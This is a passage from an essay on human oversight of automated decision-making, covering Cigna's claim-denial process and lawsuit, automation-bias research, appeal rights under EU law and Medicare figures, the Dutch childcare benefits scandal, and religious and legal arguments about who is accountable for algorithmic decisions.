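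Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It told the reporters that it had created the process to speed up payment for routine screenings, that it was incorrect to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them, and that the reviews deny nobody care because they take place after treatment. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), in which both sides of a lawsuit summarise their positions, Cigna's lawyers call the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. They write that medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information on the claim, and could work efficiently because the policies already reflected the medical research. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". That distinction may matter to the lawyers, but it matters less for oversight because the EDPS also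 counts systems that apply fixed rules as automated decision-making.

The efficiency argument has some merit. A doctor can quickly check whether a code appears on a list and need not reread the research behind a policy for every claim. But 1.2 seconds is hardly enough to read the codes, and the codes can leave out important information.

For example, Nick van Terheyden's doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency and ordered a $350 blood test, which confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary". When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although the test was the way to find one. Seven months after the test, an independent doctor judged it justified, and Cigna eventually paid.

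The first doctor could not have found this mistake by looking at the codes for longer, because the relevant facts were in the patient's record. The second doctor's letter referred to the records, but he still reached the wrong conclusion. His error seems to have come from how he applied the rule rather than from haste, although nobody outside Cigna knows how long he spent.

Nobody has published how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong, so the share of errors that the medical directors caught is unknown. Appeals would not reveal it, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. Muney thinks the process only identified claims that Cigna had a right to deny. If he were right about nearly all the claims, the doctors would have missed few errors, and the complaint would be that Cigna promised its customers a doctor's judgment and did not provide it.

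The lawsuit is largely about that promise. Patients sued in July 2023, and on 31 March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California allowed part of their case to continue (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). Courthouse News reported that he dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money. He let some of them pursue claims that Cigna had breached its duty to act in its members' interests and had broken California's unfair competition law. He explained that an interpretation under which a medical director "pushes the button" conflicted with the plan's plain language.

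At that stage a judge asks whether the allegations would support a claim if true, so the ruling did not establish how long the doctors took. The patients also rely on a Californian law that, by their account, requires licensed physicians, not computers, to decide what is medically necessary. They still have to persuade the court that signing in batches does not count as deciding.

By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The parties planned to question Cigna's remaining corporate representative in mid-October and asked the court to let them argue until March 2027 over whether the patients may sue on behalf of everyone affected. The trial was then scheduled for November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut. More than three years after the report, the average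 time per denial was still in dispute.

### Workload, time pressure and rare errors

The Cigna figures describe how little time reviewers may get, but not what they would do with more. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested a related question in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. Participants in a simplified flight simulator had to keep the aircraft on course and manage its fuel while watching an automated system that sometimes failed. They detected far fewer failures when the system's reliability was constant than when it varied. When watching the system was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently in both conditions.

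The result supports lighter workloads, but the participants were doing several tasks at once, while a reviewer with 240 files repeats a single task. The closest equivalent to the experiment would be an official who reviews recommendations while answering the telephone and writing letters. An hour free of other duties might help that official more than a smaller pile of files, but it would not remove automation bias, which also affects people with only one task.

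The EDPS relies on a 2017 paper by Cummings, mainly about aviation, for the argument that urgency can make automation bias worse. But most officials can postpone a decision, which pilots often cannot do.

*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) bears more directly on the caseload rule. It examines anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, in people who receive AI advice. In one experiment, having more time for each decision helped people move away from the AI's answer when it was wrong. In a second, the researchers gave participants more time when the AI was less confident, and explained this to them. Participants did better when the AI was wrong and had low confidence.

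This kind of rationing would let a reviewer keep a high caseload and still study some files properly. In a 480-minute day, a reviewer could spend 20 minutes on each of 12 files and one minute on each of the other 228, an average of about two minutes. Like Benanti's machine that reports its own doubt, this approach is limited by cases where the system is confident and wrong, because those files would get only one minute.

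More time may also do little when errors are rare. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports that people searching cluttered pictures for particular objects missed about 7% of them when half of the pictures contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did. People who almost never find anything apparently stop looking sooner, and a longer deadline does not by itself change that. Searching a picture differs from judging a claim, so the percentages do not transfer. But a reviewer whose system is right 99 times in 100 is in a similar position, and may not use the extra time.

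The trial with AI-trained doctors in Pakistan suggests the same limit. The doctors had about six times the two minutes that the reviewer with 240 files has for each claim, and those who received faulty recommendations still did markedly worse than those who did not. The trial did not vary the time, so it cannot show whether the doctors would have done even worse with two minutes per patient. It does show that doctors can miss many errors even with a fairly generous amount of time.

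### Deciding before seeing the answer

If people do not use extra time to check, an organisation can change the procedure so that they have to think first. Psychologists call such procedures cognitive forcing. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three of them in an experiment with 199 people. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace an ingredient to reduce the carbohydrates while keeping the flavour similar. A simulated AI advised them, sometimes wrongly.

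In one version, participants chose an answer before they saw the AI's and could then change it. In another, they had to wait for the AI's answer. In the third, they saw it only if they asked for it. Other participants saw the AI's answer immediately with an explanation, and some answered without AI.

The forcing procedures reduced overreliance compared with the explanations, which fits the evidence that explanations often just make a recommendation more persuasive. Participants disliked the procedures, however, and gave the worst ratings to those that reduced overreliance most. An office that chose its software based on staff preferences would therefore tend to choose less effective software. The procedures also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more, so they may do the least to protect claimants from the least reflective reviewers.

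Later evidence on deciding first is mixed. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi, Lungren and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read animal X-rays with the help of an AI. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI, and they found its advice less useful. They did not take longer than the others.

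Getting a reviewer to disagree with the algorithm more often is useful only if he disagrees mainly with its wrong recommendations. Suppose that deciding first makes the complacent reviewer less willing to accept recommendations in general, so that he corrects 25 of the 100 wrong ones instead of 15 but overturns 45 good ones instead of five. This leaves 120 errors instead of 90, which is worse than the 100 he would leave by approving everything. An office that cared much more about wrong refusals than wrong payments might still accept this if the procedure applied only to refusals, because more wrongly refused people would be paid.

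Whether it helps officials to answer before seeing the software's output probably depends on their skill. Those whose first answers are usually right can use them as an independent check on the software, but those who are guessing now have a reason to defend their guess. This is another reason to keep officials in practice at deciding claims themselves.

Deciding first also adds work that was not apparent in the X-ray study. Radiologists have to look at the image in any case, but an official who must decide a claim before seeing the recommendation does the whole job, which took 30 minutes in the earlier example. If officials did this for every file, the software would save no labour. If they did it for one file in 20 and spent two minutes on each of the rest, 1,000 files would take about seven working days, compared with four if every file took two minutes and 62.5 without software.

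A sample that small barely changes the number of errors, because it would contain only about five of the 100 wrong recommendations. It is mainly useful as a measurement. For tasks that are not urgent, the EDPS suggests asking operators for their decision before showing them the system's, to detect automation bias. Suppose an official's own answer differs from the system's in six files out of 50, and she keeps her answer in only one after seeing the recommendation. Someone can then study the other five to find out whether the system corrected her or she gave way when she was right. An ordinary log of approvals lacks this information because it records only her final answer.

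A compulsory wait is simpler. An office could block the approve button for 30 seconds on each file, which would take two hours a day from a reviewer with 240 files, but the reviewer may not use that time to examine the file. Waiting for the AI's answer, as participants in the meal experiment did, at least gives people time to think about the problem on their own, whereas a wait after the answer appears gives them more time to get used to that answer.

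### Minutes on the clock

The evidence suggests that extra time mainly makes a higher catch rate possible, without guaranteeing it. The anchoring experiment is the best evidence that extra time alone can raise the catch rate, but its decisions were short and artificial. Too little time can reduce the catch rate to almost nothing, because a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim cannot find an error that requires opening a file.

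The EDPS draws on a 2024 analysis by Sterz and colleagues, who name four necessary conditions for effective oversight. The reviewer needs a means to override the system, access to the relevant information, the freedom to act, and intentions that fit the role. Meeting each condition takes time, though time is not listed separately. A medical director with 20 minutes but only two codes to look at would still lack the relevant information. Staff who processed Robodebt notices in Australia could override the system, at least in theory. Many approved the notices without proper review, partly because management's performance targets rewarded the number of notices and not their accuracy. If the targets had stayed the same, a smaller caseload might have led management to ask for more notices.

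Speed targets matter as much as caseloads. An employer who allows 20 minutes per file but praises the person who finishes first has in effect set a shorter limit. The scorecards at Cigna and the targets at Robodebt both measured output, so anyone who slowed down to question a recommendation would have looked like a poor worker. Benanti's idea of friction can have an effect in such offices only if employers stop penalising people for slowing down.

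Time records can show an inspector that reviews were too short, but not that they were careful. If a careful person needs at least three minutes to open the documents and compare them with the recommendation, an average of 1.2 seconds shows that reviewers did not do so in most files, even if no one knows which decisions were wrong. An average of 20 minutes shows only that the files were open. To learn whether reviewers used the time, the inspector would have to plant errors or compare their answers from before and after they saw the recommendation. A legal minimum time per file would therefore help expose the worst offices, but an office could meet it by leaving files open without reading them.

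## Letting affected people contest decisions

Some wrong decisions will reach the people they concern, however long officials spend on each file. Contestability is an affected person's ability to challenge a decision and have it reconsidered. Unlike explanations, training and extra time, it relies on someone outside the office who has a strong motive to correct the error.

### Recourse and mercy

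In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV asks for avenues of recourse (paragraph 71) and describes a kind of exclusion that is hard to object to because it looks neutral (paragraphs 102 and 103). A claimant can complain when an official insults her while refusing her claim, but she has nothing to point to when the refusal is based on a score of 83 out of 100, even if the score is high because of where she was born.

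In paragraph 104 he goes further and treats a system that excludes people without appeal as already unjust, which suggests that the injustice does not depend on how many mistakes the system makes. An office can hardly know that its system is very accurate if the people it refuses cannot report errors. This is one reply to the possible objection that a correct refusal wrongs nobody, so an appeal against a very accurate system would waste public money.

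The second part of the religious argument concerns mercy. Paragraph 102 quotes Pope Francis's *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to Participants in the "Minerva Dialogues"* (2023), a speech to scientists, engineers, business leaders, lawyers and philosophers at a yearly meeting in Rome. Francis asked for caution in delegating judgments to algorithms that process data on a person's characteristics and past behaviour. He said that society's prejudices can contaminate such data, and that a person's past behaviour "should not be used to deny him or her the opportunity ...".

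A score is slow to reflect a change in someone's behavior because it compares their record with other people's. A man who stopped gambling in January has almost the same record in March as a man who did not, so the software will treat them alike until enough new data arrives. An appeal at least lets him tell someone that he has stopped.

Most people who appeal claim that the office has made a mistake, but he would be accepting the facts and asking for an exception. A reviewer who may only check whether the office applied its rule correctly would have to turn him down. Mercy therefore requires a reviewer with some power to depart from the rule. But reviewers may use that power unequally, as the American judges in Green's evidence did, and people who write good letters will probably get more exceptions than others. Requiring written reasons for every exception would at least let an outsider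 compare them.

Read strictly, Francis's sentence would also forbid a bank from considering whether an applicant repaid earlier loans. On a milder reading, the past may count but never determine the decision. This reading is easier to defend and fits better with a demand for appeals.

### What a working appeal needs

An office may formally offer an appeal that nobody can use. A usable appeal needs at least five things.

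| Requirement | What the claimant loses without it |
|---|---|
| Notice of the decision and of the software's part in it | She does not know that there is anything to contest |
| Reasons | She cannot tell which fact or rule to dispute |
| A reviewer with the power to reverse the decision | She can win the argument and still lose the benefit |
| A deadline for the answer | The office can defeat her by waiting |
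| Protection while the appeal runs | The harm happens before the correction |

Protecting people while they appeal is the hardest part to design. Suppose a woman's housing benefit is €700 a month and her appeal takes six months. If the office stops paying at once, she will be €4,200 behind with the rent by the time she wins, and may already have lost her home. If the office keeps paying and she loses, she will owe it €4,200. Some people would also appeal hopeless cases to keep the money coming. A shorter deadline reduces all of these problems, since after one month the sum is only €700. The office also needs a reason to meet the deadline, such as a rule that the claimant wins if the office answers late.

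### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, tens of thousands of parents could not effectively contest accusations of fraud. The state reimburses up to 96% of childcare costs for low-income families and a third for high-income ones. It pays in advance and calculates the exact entitlement later, so a correction can leave a family owing money, and poorer families can owe more because they receive more.

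Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reconstructs how the tax authorities, who run the scheme, looked for inaccurate claims. In 2013 they adopted a "risk classification model", built by comparing correct and incorrect past applications. It used several dozen risk factors, each worth a number of points, and adjusted itself as it learned. The more an application resembled earlier inaccurate ones, the higher its score. One factor was Dutch citizenship, and applicants without it received higher scores.

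The authorities approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent those with the highest scores to a civil servant, who was not told why the score was high. The civil servant could label parents as fraudsters for even a small mistake. A missing signature on the childcare contract was enough for the authorities to reclaim everything they had paid and stop all future payments.

Amnesty International gives no figures on how often civil servants accepted the score, so the case cannot be used to measure automation bias. But the conditions favored it. Officials who opened a file knew only that the software suspected the family, and could not judge whether the suspicion was reasonable. The tax authorities also had a financial incentive to accept it, since they had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of detecting them.

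Hardly any of the five requirements was in place. As soon as the model selected a family, its payments were suspended. The authorities then asked parents for more evidence, but often did not answer when parents asked what was missing or wrong. They often refused to let parents see their files, and they handled complaints two years after receiving them. If parents labelled as fraudsters had to repay more than €3,000, the authorities also recorded, without any check, that they had acted deliberately or with gross negligence. Those parents lost the right to repay in instalments, and the full sum could easily reach tens of thousands of euros.

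Better procedures would not have saved everyone, because the rules themselves were so strict. A parent who really had forgotten a signature would have lost even with a careful, independent reviewer, who would have been bound by the same rule. A right to appeal achieves very little when the reviewer has no room for mercy. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court for these cases, upheld the strict reading of the law until October 2019.

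The parents also could not contest the discrimination, because they did not know about it. The government had not disclosed that its model used nationality. The government later told Amnesty International that taking citizenship into account did not make nationality a risk factor. Amnesty reasonably rejected this because not being Dutch raised a person's score.

Official bodies took years to establish what had happened. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the authorities' treatment of 232 families and recommended compensation, but his report was not binding and the government ignored it. Parents also raised concerns with the Dutch Data Protection Authority that year. It began investigating in 2019 and concluded in July 2020 that the model's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. It also complained that the tax authorities had repeatedly misled it. In December 2020 a parliamentary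 committee called the injustice unprecedented, and the cabinet fell the following month.

By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward and 19,000 of them had received at least €30,000. The compensation covered discrimination that civil servants added when they handled a case, but not discrimination by the model itself. Amnesty International acknowledges that the model was one cause among several. The harsh rules would have ruined families without it, though perhaps not the same ones.

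The scandal does not seem to have ended the practice. Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024) reported the Data Protection Authority's view that "very little has changed" since the parliamentary inquiry. In May 2026 a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times' news page *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality*.

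### What European law gives the claimant

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. If the exception is based on a law, as it often will be for a welfare office, that law must contain suitable safeguards.

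As Green pointed out, the word "solely" lets an organisation escape the rule by having a person sign off on the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. SCHUFA told her the score and, in broad terms, how it calculated such scores, but withheld the details and pointed out that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the law would have a gap, because SCHUFA would escape the rules by not making the decision, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

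This is close to the EDPS's view that Durham's custody officers had little real say in the final decision because they habitually followed the score. The point matters for the whole debate on oversight, because a signature no longer guarantees that the law will treat a decision as human. The case concerned a score that one company passed to another, so a court would still have to settle how far the reasoning applies to an office that scores its own claimants. It is also hard to prove that an office "draws strongly" on a score. If a claimant learned that the complacent reviewer in the earlier example agreed with the software 98% of the time, they could argue that the office draws strongly on it, but the office could reply that the software is usually right.

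In February 2025 the same Court ruled on what the affected person should be told. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her insufficiently creditworthy. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used on her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that the company might tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it has to give the information to the regulator or the court, which weighs the customer's interest against the company's.

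Telling claimants what would have changed the result is especially useful for an appeal, because they then know which fact to challenge. It might also have exposed the Dutch model early. A letter that read "your score would have been lower if you were a Dutch citizen" would have given every family that received it a strong case, and the press would probably have reported it quickly.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that an organisation takes on the basis of a high-risk system's output, so it can apply even if a person made the final decision. Someone who suffers a serious adverse effect can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Amnesty International made a similar recommendation after the Dutch scandal, calling for affected people to get meaningful information regardless of how much a human was involved. But Article 86 does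 not provide a reviewer, a deadline or protection during an appeal, so the claimant has to find those in national law.

It is also unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. It was due to apply from August 2026, and the chapter on high-risk systems that the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed does not include it. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules defining these systems for uses such as benefits now start in December 2027. An office could plausibly argue that the right does not exist until then. The older right, in Article 22, may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording it, partly to make clear that a company may automate a decision needed for a contract even when a person could have made it.

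### How many people appeal

Rights of appeal help only those who use them, and the best large set of figures on their use comes from American health insurance. Medicare Advantage is the version of the public Medicare programme that private insurers run, and almost all its members need the insurer's approval before some kinds of treatment. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health policy organisation KFF, uses data that the insurers must submit to the government.

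In 2024 the insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests, or 7.7% of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, up from 7.5% in 2019. The insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials, and the rate was above 80% in every year from 2019 to 2024. About 470,000 appeals led to 380,000 reversals, and about 3.6 million denials went unchallenged.

The four-fifths reversal rate cannot be assumed to hold for unchallenged denials, because people probably appeal more often when they have a good case. KFF also points out that some first requests may have lacked the right documents, in which case the denial was correct at the time. About 9% of all denials were reversed on appeal, and the true share of bad denials could be slightly or much higher. The figures cover all denials, whether or not software had recommended them.

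Appeal rates and outcomes vary widely between insurers. Kaiser's members appealed 1.6% of denials and won 51% of those appeals, while members of CVS plans appealed 19.9%. Centene denied 12.3% of requests, the second-highest share, and reversed 95.5% of appealed denials. An insurer that reverses 19 out of 20 appealed denials has a problem either with its first decisions or with how it asks for documents, and it could find out which by reading a few hundred of its own files.

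The success rate of appeals varies widely. In government-run traditional Medicare, which requires approval for far fewer services, people appealed 6.4% of denials in 2022 and won 28.7% of those appeals. For medical equipment, they appealed only 1.5% of denials but won 63.9% of the time, while for ambulance transport they appealed 19.6% and won 26.3%. A low number of appeals is therefore poor evidence that the original decisions were good, although offices under criticism often cite it.

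Applying these rates to the earlier example gives a modest result. Suppose all 100 wrong recommendations are refusals and the complacent reviewer corrects 15 of them, leaving 85 people wrongly refused. The table shows what happens to these people under different arrangements.

| Arrangement | Wrong refusals repaired | Still standing |
|---|---|---|
| One in ten appeals, and eight in ten of those win | 7 | 78 |
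| Half appeal, and eight in ten of those win | 34 | 51 |
| A second complacent reviewer checks every refusal and corrects 15% of the errors | 13 | 72 |
| An alert reviewer checks every refusal and corrects 60% of the errors | 51 | 34 |

The first row is roughly the American situation. Perfect appeal reviewers would hardly improve it, because only eight or nine of the 85 people appeal. Raising the number of appeals would help much more, which is an argument for plain letters, free help and a form that takes five minutes. Even a second reviewer as careless as the first would correct more errors than voluntary appeals do, provided the two made their mistakes independently.

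Automatic review costs more because someone has to check every refusal, including the correct ones. However, it does not depend on the claimant's confidence, language skills or free time, an advantage the numbers do not measure. The Dutch scandal fell hardest on families with low incomes or an immigrant background, who may well have had less of all three.

### Patterns in the reversals

Correcting seven errors in a thousand files does little for the other 78 people, but the corrections can show the office where errors are concentrated. In an earlier example, 40 of the 100 errors were in the 60 files on seasonal workers. If the reviewer misses 85% of the errors in every kind of file, and people appeal and win at the rates in the first row, 10,000 files produce about 68 reversals. Around 27 of them will come from seasonal workers, who account for only 6% of the files. A manager who sorted the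 reversals by occupation would see this pattern.

The method fails if the people the system harms most are also the least likely to appeal. If one in 40 wrongly refused seasonal workers appealed, compared with one in ten of the others, there would be about seven reversals for seasonal workers and 41 for everyone else, and the difference could look like chance. An office should therefore compare both appeal rates and results between groups, and plant errors or draw random samples where few people complain.

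Someone also has to be able to see the data. American insurers report appeals for each contract as a whole, so outsiders cannot tell which treatments they wrongly deny. KFF reports that the agency that runs Medicare is collecting figures by plan and service in a pilot programme this year and expects to require them from all plans in 2027. In the Netherlands, evidence of discrimination emerged only when a regulator examined the model itself. Parents could not have found it by comparing their letters, because the letters gave no reasons.

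### Whether the reviewers change

Reversals might also make the first reviewer more careful, but only if the reviewer hears about them. Cigna's medical directors would not have learned about reversals from their speed scorecards.

Telling reviewers about their reversals could backfire. The complacent reviewer lets 85 wrong refusals through but learns of only seven. If he judges his work by the reversals, he will believe he wrongly refuses fewer than one person in a hundred, when the real figure is more than eight. A record that looks this good makes people stop checking. He would also need to know the estimated total of wrong refusals, or see each reversed file in enough detail to recognise similar cases.

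Appeals also reveal mostly one kind of error, since hardly anyone appeals against a payment they shouldn't have received. An official who wanted fewer reversals could get them by approving doubtful claims, without reading any file more closely. In an office like the Dutch one, where management needed to recover money, officials were also under pressure to reject such claims, and that pressure was probably stronger. An organisation could find out which effect is stronger by sending detailed reports of reversals to half of its reviewers, chosen at random, and then planting the same errors in both groups' files.

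The person who hears the appeal may also be biased. She often sees both the software's recommendation and a colleague's signature approving it, which gives her two reasons to leave the decision alone, even though the colleague may not have judged the case independently. In Nick van Terheyden's case, it took an independent doctor to reverse Cigna's refusal.

American insurers reverse most of their denials on appeal, which suggests that this bias is far from total. One likely reason is that an appeal brings new material, such as a doctor's letter or a missing record, that the second reviewer can weigh against the first decision. Another is that the file no longer looks routine once someone has taken the trouble to write. It is also possible that some insurers deny freely in the first round because they have learned that few people appeal, and then give way to those who do.

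An office can make an appeal more likely to correct a mistake by giving it to someone who did not make the first decision, and by having that person read the claimant's evidence and write down a provisional answer before seeing the score. The experiments on deciding first had mixed results when people judged the same material as the machine. An appeal reviewer has a better chance of catching an error because she has evidence that the machine never had. However, a claimant who has been given no reasons for the decision cannot know what evidence to send, and the second reviewer will then see the same file as the first.

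## Naming who is responsible

A successful appeal corrects a mistake but doesn't settle who should answer for it. Accountability means that an identifiable person or body must justify a decision and repair any harm it causes. Religious writers agree on accountability more widely than on any other proposal. It is also the easiest for an institution to adopt, because the simplest version only requires putting a name on a form.

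### Why the machine cannot answer for it

The proposal has a theological basis. In paragraph 39 of *Antiqua et Nova*, the dicasteries write that only the human being, not the machine, is a moral agent, who decides freely, accepts the consequences and can follow the voice of conscience. Software that wrongly refuses a woman housing benefit cannot regret it, and punishing the software would not help her. In paragraph 44 the dicasteries conclude that ultimate responsibility for decisions made with AI should rest with "the human decision-makers", and they call for accountability for the use of AI at each stage of the process.

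American evangelicals had taken a similar position in April 2019, when the Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC) of the Southern Baptist Convention launched *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles*. The ERLC reports that more than 60 evangelical leaders signed it. In the first article, available on the ERLC's website, the signatories affirm that God created each human being in his image, with equal worth, dignity and moral agency. In the third, they welcome AI as an aid to moral decision-making but deny "that humans can or should cede our moral accountability or responsibilities" to it (Christianity Today, 2019). They also call technology "incapable of possessing the capacity for moral agency or responsibility", as quoted in Baptist Standard's *Evangelicals raise spiritual questions about artificial intelligence*.

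The phrase "can or should" combines two claims. If people cannot hand their responsibility to a machine, an official who signs without reading remains responsible whatever he believes. But people can act as though they had handed it over, and "should" means that they ought not to.

The theological premise that a machine cannot be responsible implies only that anyone responsible for a wrong refusal must be a person. There may be no such person, because everyone involved may have acted reasonably, and if there is one, it may not be the person who signed. The dicasteries seem to recognise this difficulty, since they call it crucial to identify and define who bears responsibility, particularly for systems that can learn.

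Leo XIV discusses accountability in paragraph 105 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, and in paragraphs 199 and 200 he requires a traceable chain of responsibility in war. The evangelical signatories likewise deny that people can delegate "moral culpability in war" to AI. A traceable chain would let a court find out who approved a target. It would not show whether that person exercised any judgment, because a commander who approved the target in two seconds would be as easy to trace as one who took an hour.

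### Which human being

"The human decision-makers" could mean the official who approves a refusal or the minister who bought the software. In paragraph 46 of the Vatican's note, responsibility starts with those who develop, produce, manage and oversee AI systems, and users share it. Those who use AI for a task and follow its results are "ultimately responsible for the power they have delegated". The official who clicks "approve" has usually delegated nothing, because her employer gave the power to the software and assigned her to work with it. On a careful reading, most of the responsibility therefore falls on the employer. The dicasteries also want the law to hold "all legal entities" accountable, which would include companies and public bodies.

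They add in paragraph 53 that no single individual can completely oversee the vast datasets that AI systems use. An office that made one person responsible for everything its software did would therefore be giving that person an impossible job. Making people accountable at each stage is more realistic. In a benefits office, it might look like this.

| Person or body | What they control | What they could fairly answer for |
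|---|---|---|
| Software company | Data, design and testing | Errors it knew about or did not look for |
| Head of the office | Whether to use the system, and for which decisions | Using it for decisions it is unfit for |
| Manager | Caseloads, targets and training | Leaving reviewers unable to check |
| Reviewer | One recommendation at a time | Approving what the file plainly contradicted |

A single wrong refusal can involve all four. Suppose the software misreads the income of seasonal workers. The company may have known this, the head of the office may never have asked, the manager may have allowed two minutes per file, and the reviewer may have overlooked a payslip. If the office names only the reviewer, the other three causes will remain when the next seasonal worker applies.

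### Whether answerable people look harder

Accountability might also prevent mistakes, because a reviewer who expects to defend a decision has a reason to open the file before making it. Psychologists began testing this idea in the 1990s, mostly with flight simulators.

*Automation*, a report to NASA by the psychologist Linda Skitka, shows how people behaved without any such pressure. Eighty students flew simulated flights in which they had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge moving into the red. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. It missed six events and gave a wrong instruction for six others. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their other instruments were always right.

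Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while those without it missed 0.18 of them. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none. The aid still improved performance overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with 84 without it.

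These students underestimated the aid's accuracy, putting it at about 81% when it was about 94%, but they obeyed it anyway. General scepticism about software may therefore do little to protect a reviewer. Accountability might do more, since the correct reading was on the same screen and the students only needed a reason to use it.

In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) tested accountability as a way to reduce this bias in two groups. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick ran a fuller experiment in 2000. Participants who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. Wilkins, in a thesis at Arizona State University, cites this experiment and a 2017 study by Shah and Bliss as evidence that accountability can improve performance. Wilkins also finds surprisingly little research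 on accountability when people work with machines, compared with research on accountability between people.

It makes a difference what people answer for, since Cigna's scorecards also held its medical directors accountable, but for speed.

Experienced professionals responded differently. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues asked airline pilots to fly simulated flights in which they could make both kinds of error. Imposing accountability on the pilots made no significant difference. But pilots who reported feeling accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation checked it against other instruments more often and made fewer errors.

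This second finding is weaker than the first because the researchers did not control which pilots felt accountable. Careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, and pilots who had just flown well may have found it easier to say they did. Imposed accountability may have had no effect because pilots already answer for their passengers' lives and their own licences, so an experimenter's extra demand adds little, while students in a laboratory start with almost nothing at stake. If so, new accountability would help most in offices where nobody has ever had to defend an approval.

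Automation may also weaken the sense of responsibility that seems to help officials oversee algorithms, even when they are still named as responsible for the decisions. Cummings, in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, warns that accountability could erode if computer systems weaken users' sense of moral agency and responsibility. Green cites research that supports this concern and wants agencies to monitor the effect after they adopt an algorithm.

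Even a reviewer who dreads answering for a mistake will relax if mistakes rarely come to light. Suppose answering for one wrong approval feels as bad to her as ten hours of extra work, and one recommendation in ten is wrong. In the earlier appeals example, only about 8% of the errors the reviewer missed came to light. A check that is sure to find any error is then worth about five minutes of her time per file (10% of 8% of 600 minutes). If the office audited enough files to find half of the errors, the same check would be worth 30 minutes. Harsher punishment would have a similar effect in theory, but audits are easier to bear than threats and also find errors that the office can repair.

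### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame in a similar way, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

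Green gives an example from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. Representatives of the three companies behind the system immediately blamed the investigators. The police chief also blamed them on national television, complaining of "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". By then the department had disciplined the detective and the commanding officer.

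The investigators could have done better, as Green accepts, and an arrest is serious enough that disciplining them may have been fair. But the department's leaders had chosen the system. They adopted it despite opposition from many residents, in the American city with the largest share of Black inhabitants, although the technology was known to be less accurate on Black faces. The chief admitted that it was wrong 96% of the time.

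At that rate, 96 of every 100 matches would be wrong, and better investigators could not have made the system safe. A reviewer who rejected 60% of the wrong matches, like the alert reviewer in the earlier examples, would still let through 38 of them, along with at most four right ones. Only the people who bought or built the system could change that ratio, so disciplining two officers does not improve it.

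Green also notes that organisations can describe the same software in two ways. Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm for job seekers as objective and precise, but when critics objected, called it only a "second opinion" that a person reviews. An agency that does this can take credit when the software is right and blame the reviewer when it is wrong. A rule that makes the reviewer "ultimately responsible" would help it do so, which is why the ambiguity in the Vatican's phrase matters.

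### When agreement is the safe choice

Blame can also make reviewers agree with the system more often. An official who follows a wrong recommendation can point out that the system recommended it and that her colleagues would have done the same, but if she overrides a right one, she has only her own judgment to point to.

Suppose a doctor is 60% sure that the software's recommendation is wrong and her own plan is right, and 40% sure of the reverse. She guesses that an injured patient would sue successfully in 10% of cases where she had followed the software and in 30% of cases where she had overridden it. Her risk of losing a lawsuit is then 6% if she follows the software (60% of 10%) and 12% if she overrides it (40% of 30%). Following the software is legally safer for the doctor even though her own plan is better for the patient. With these figures, overriding would be safer for her only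 if she were more than 75% sure of her own plan.

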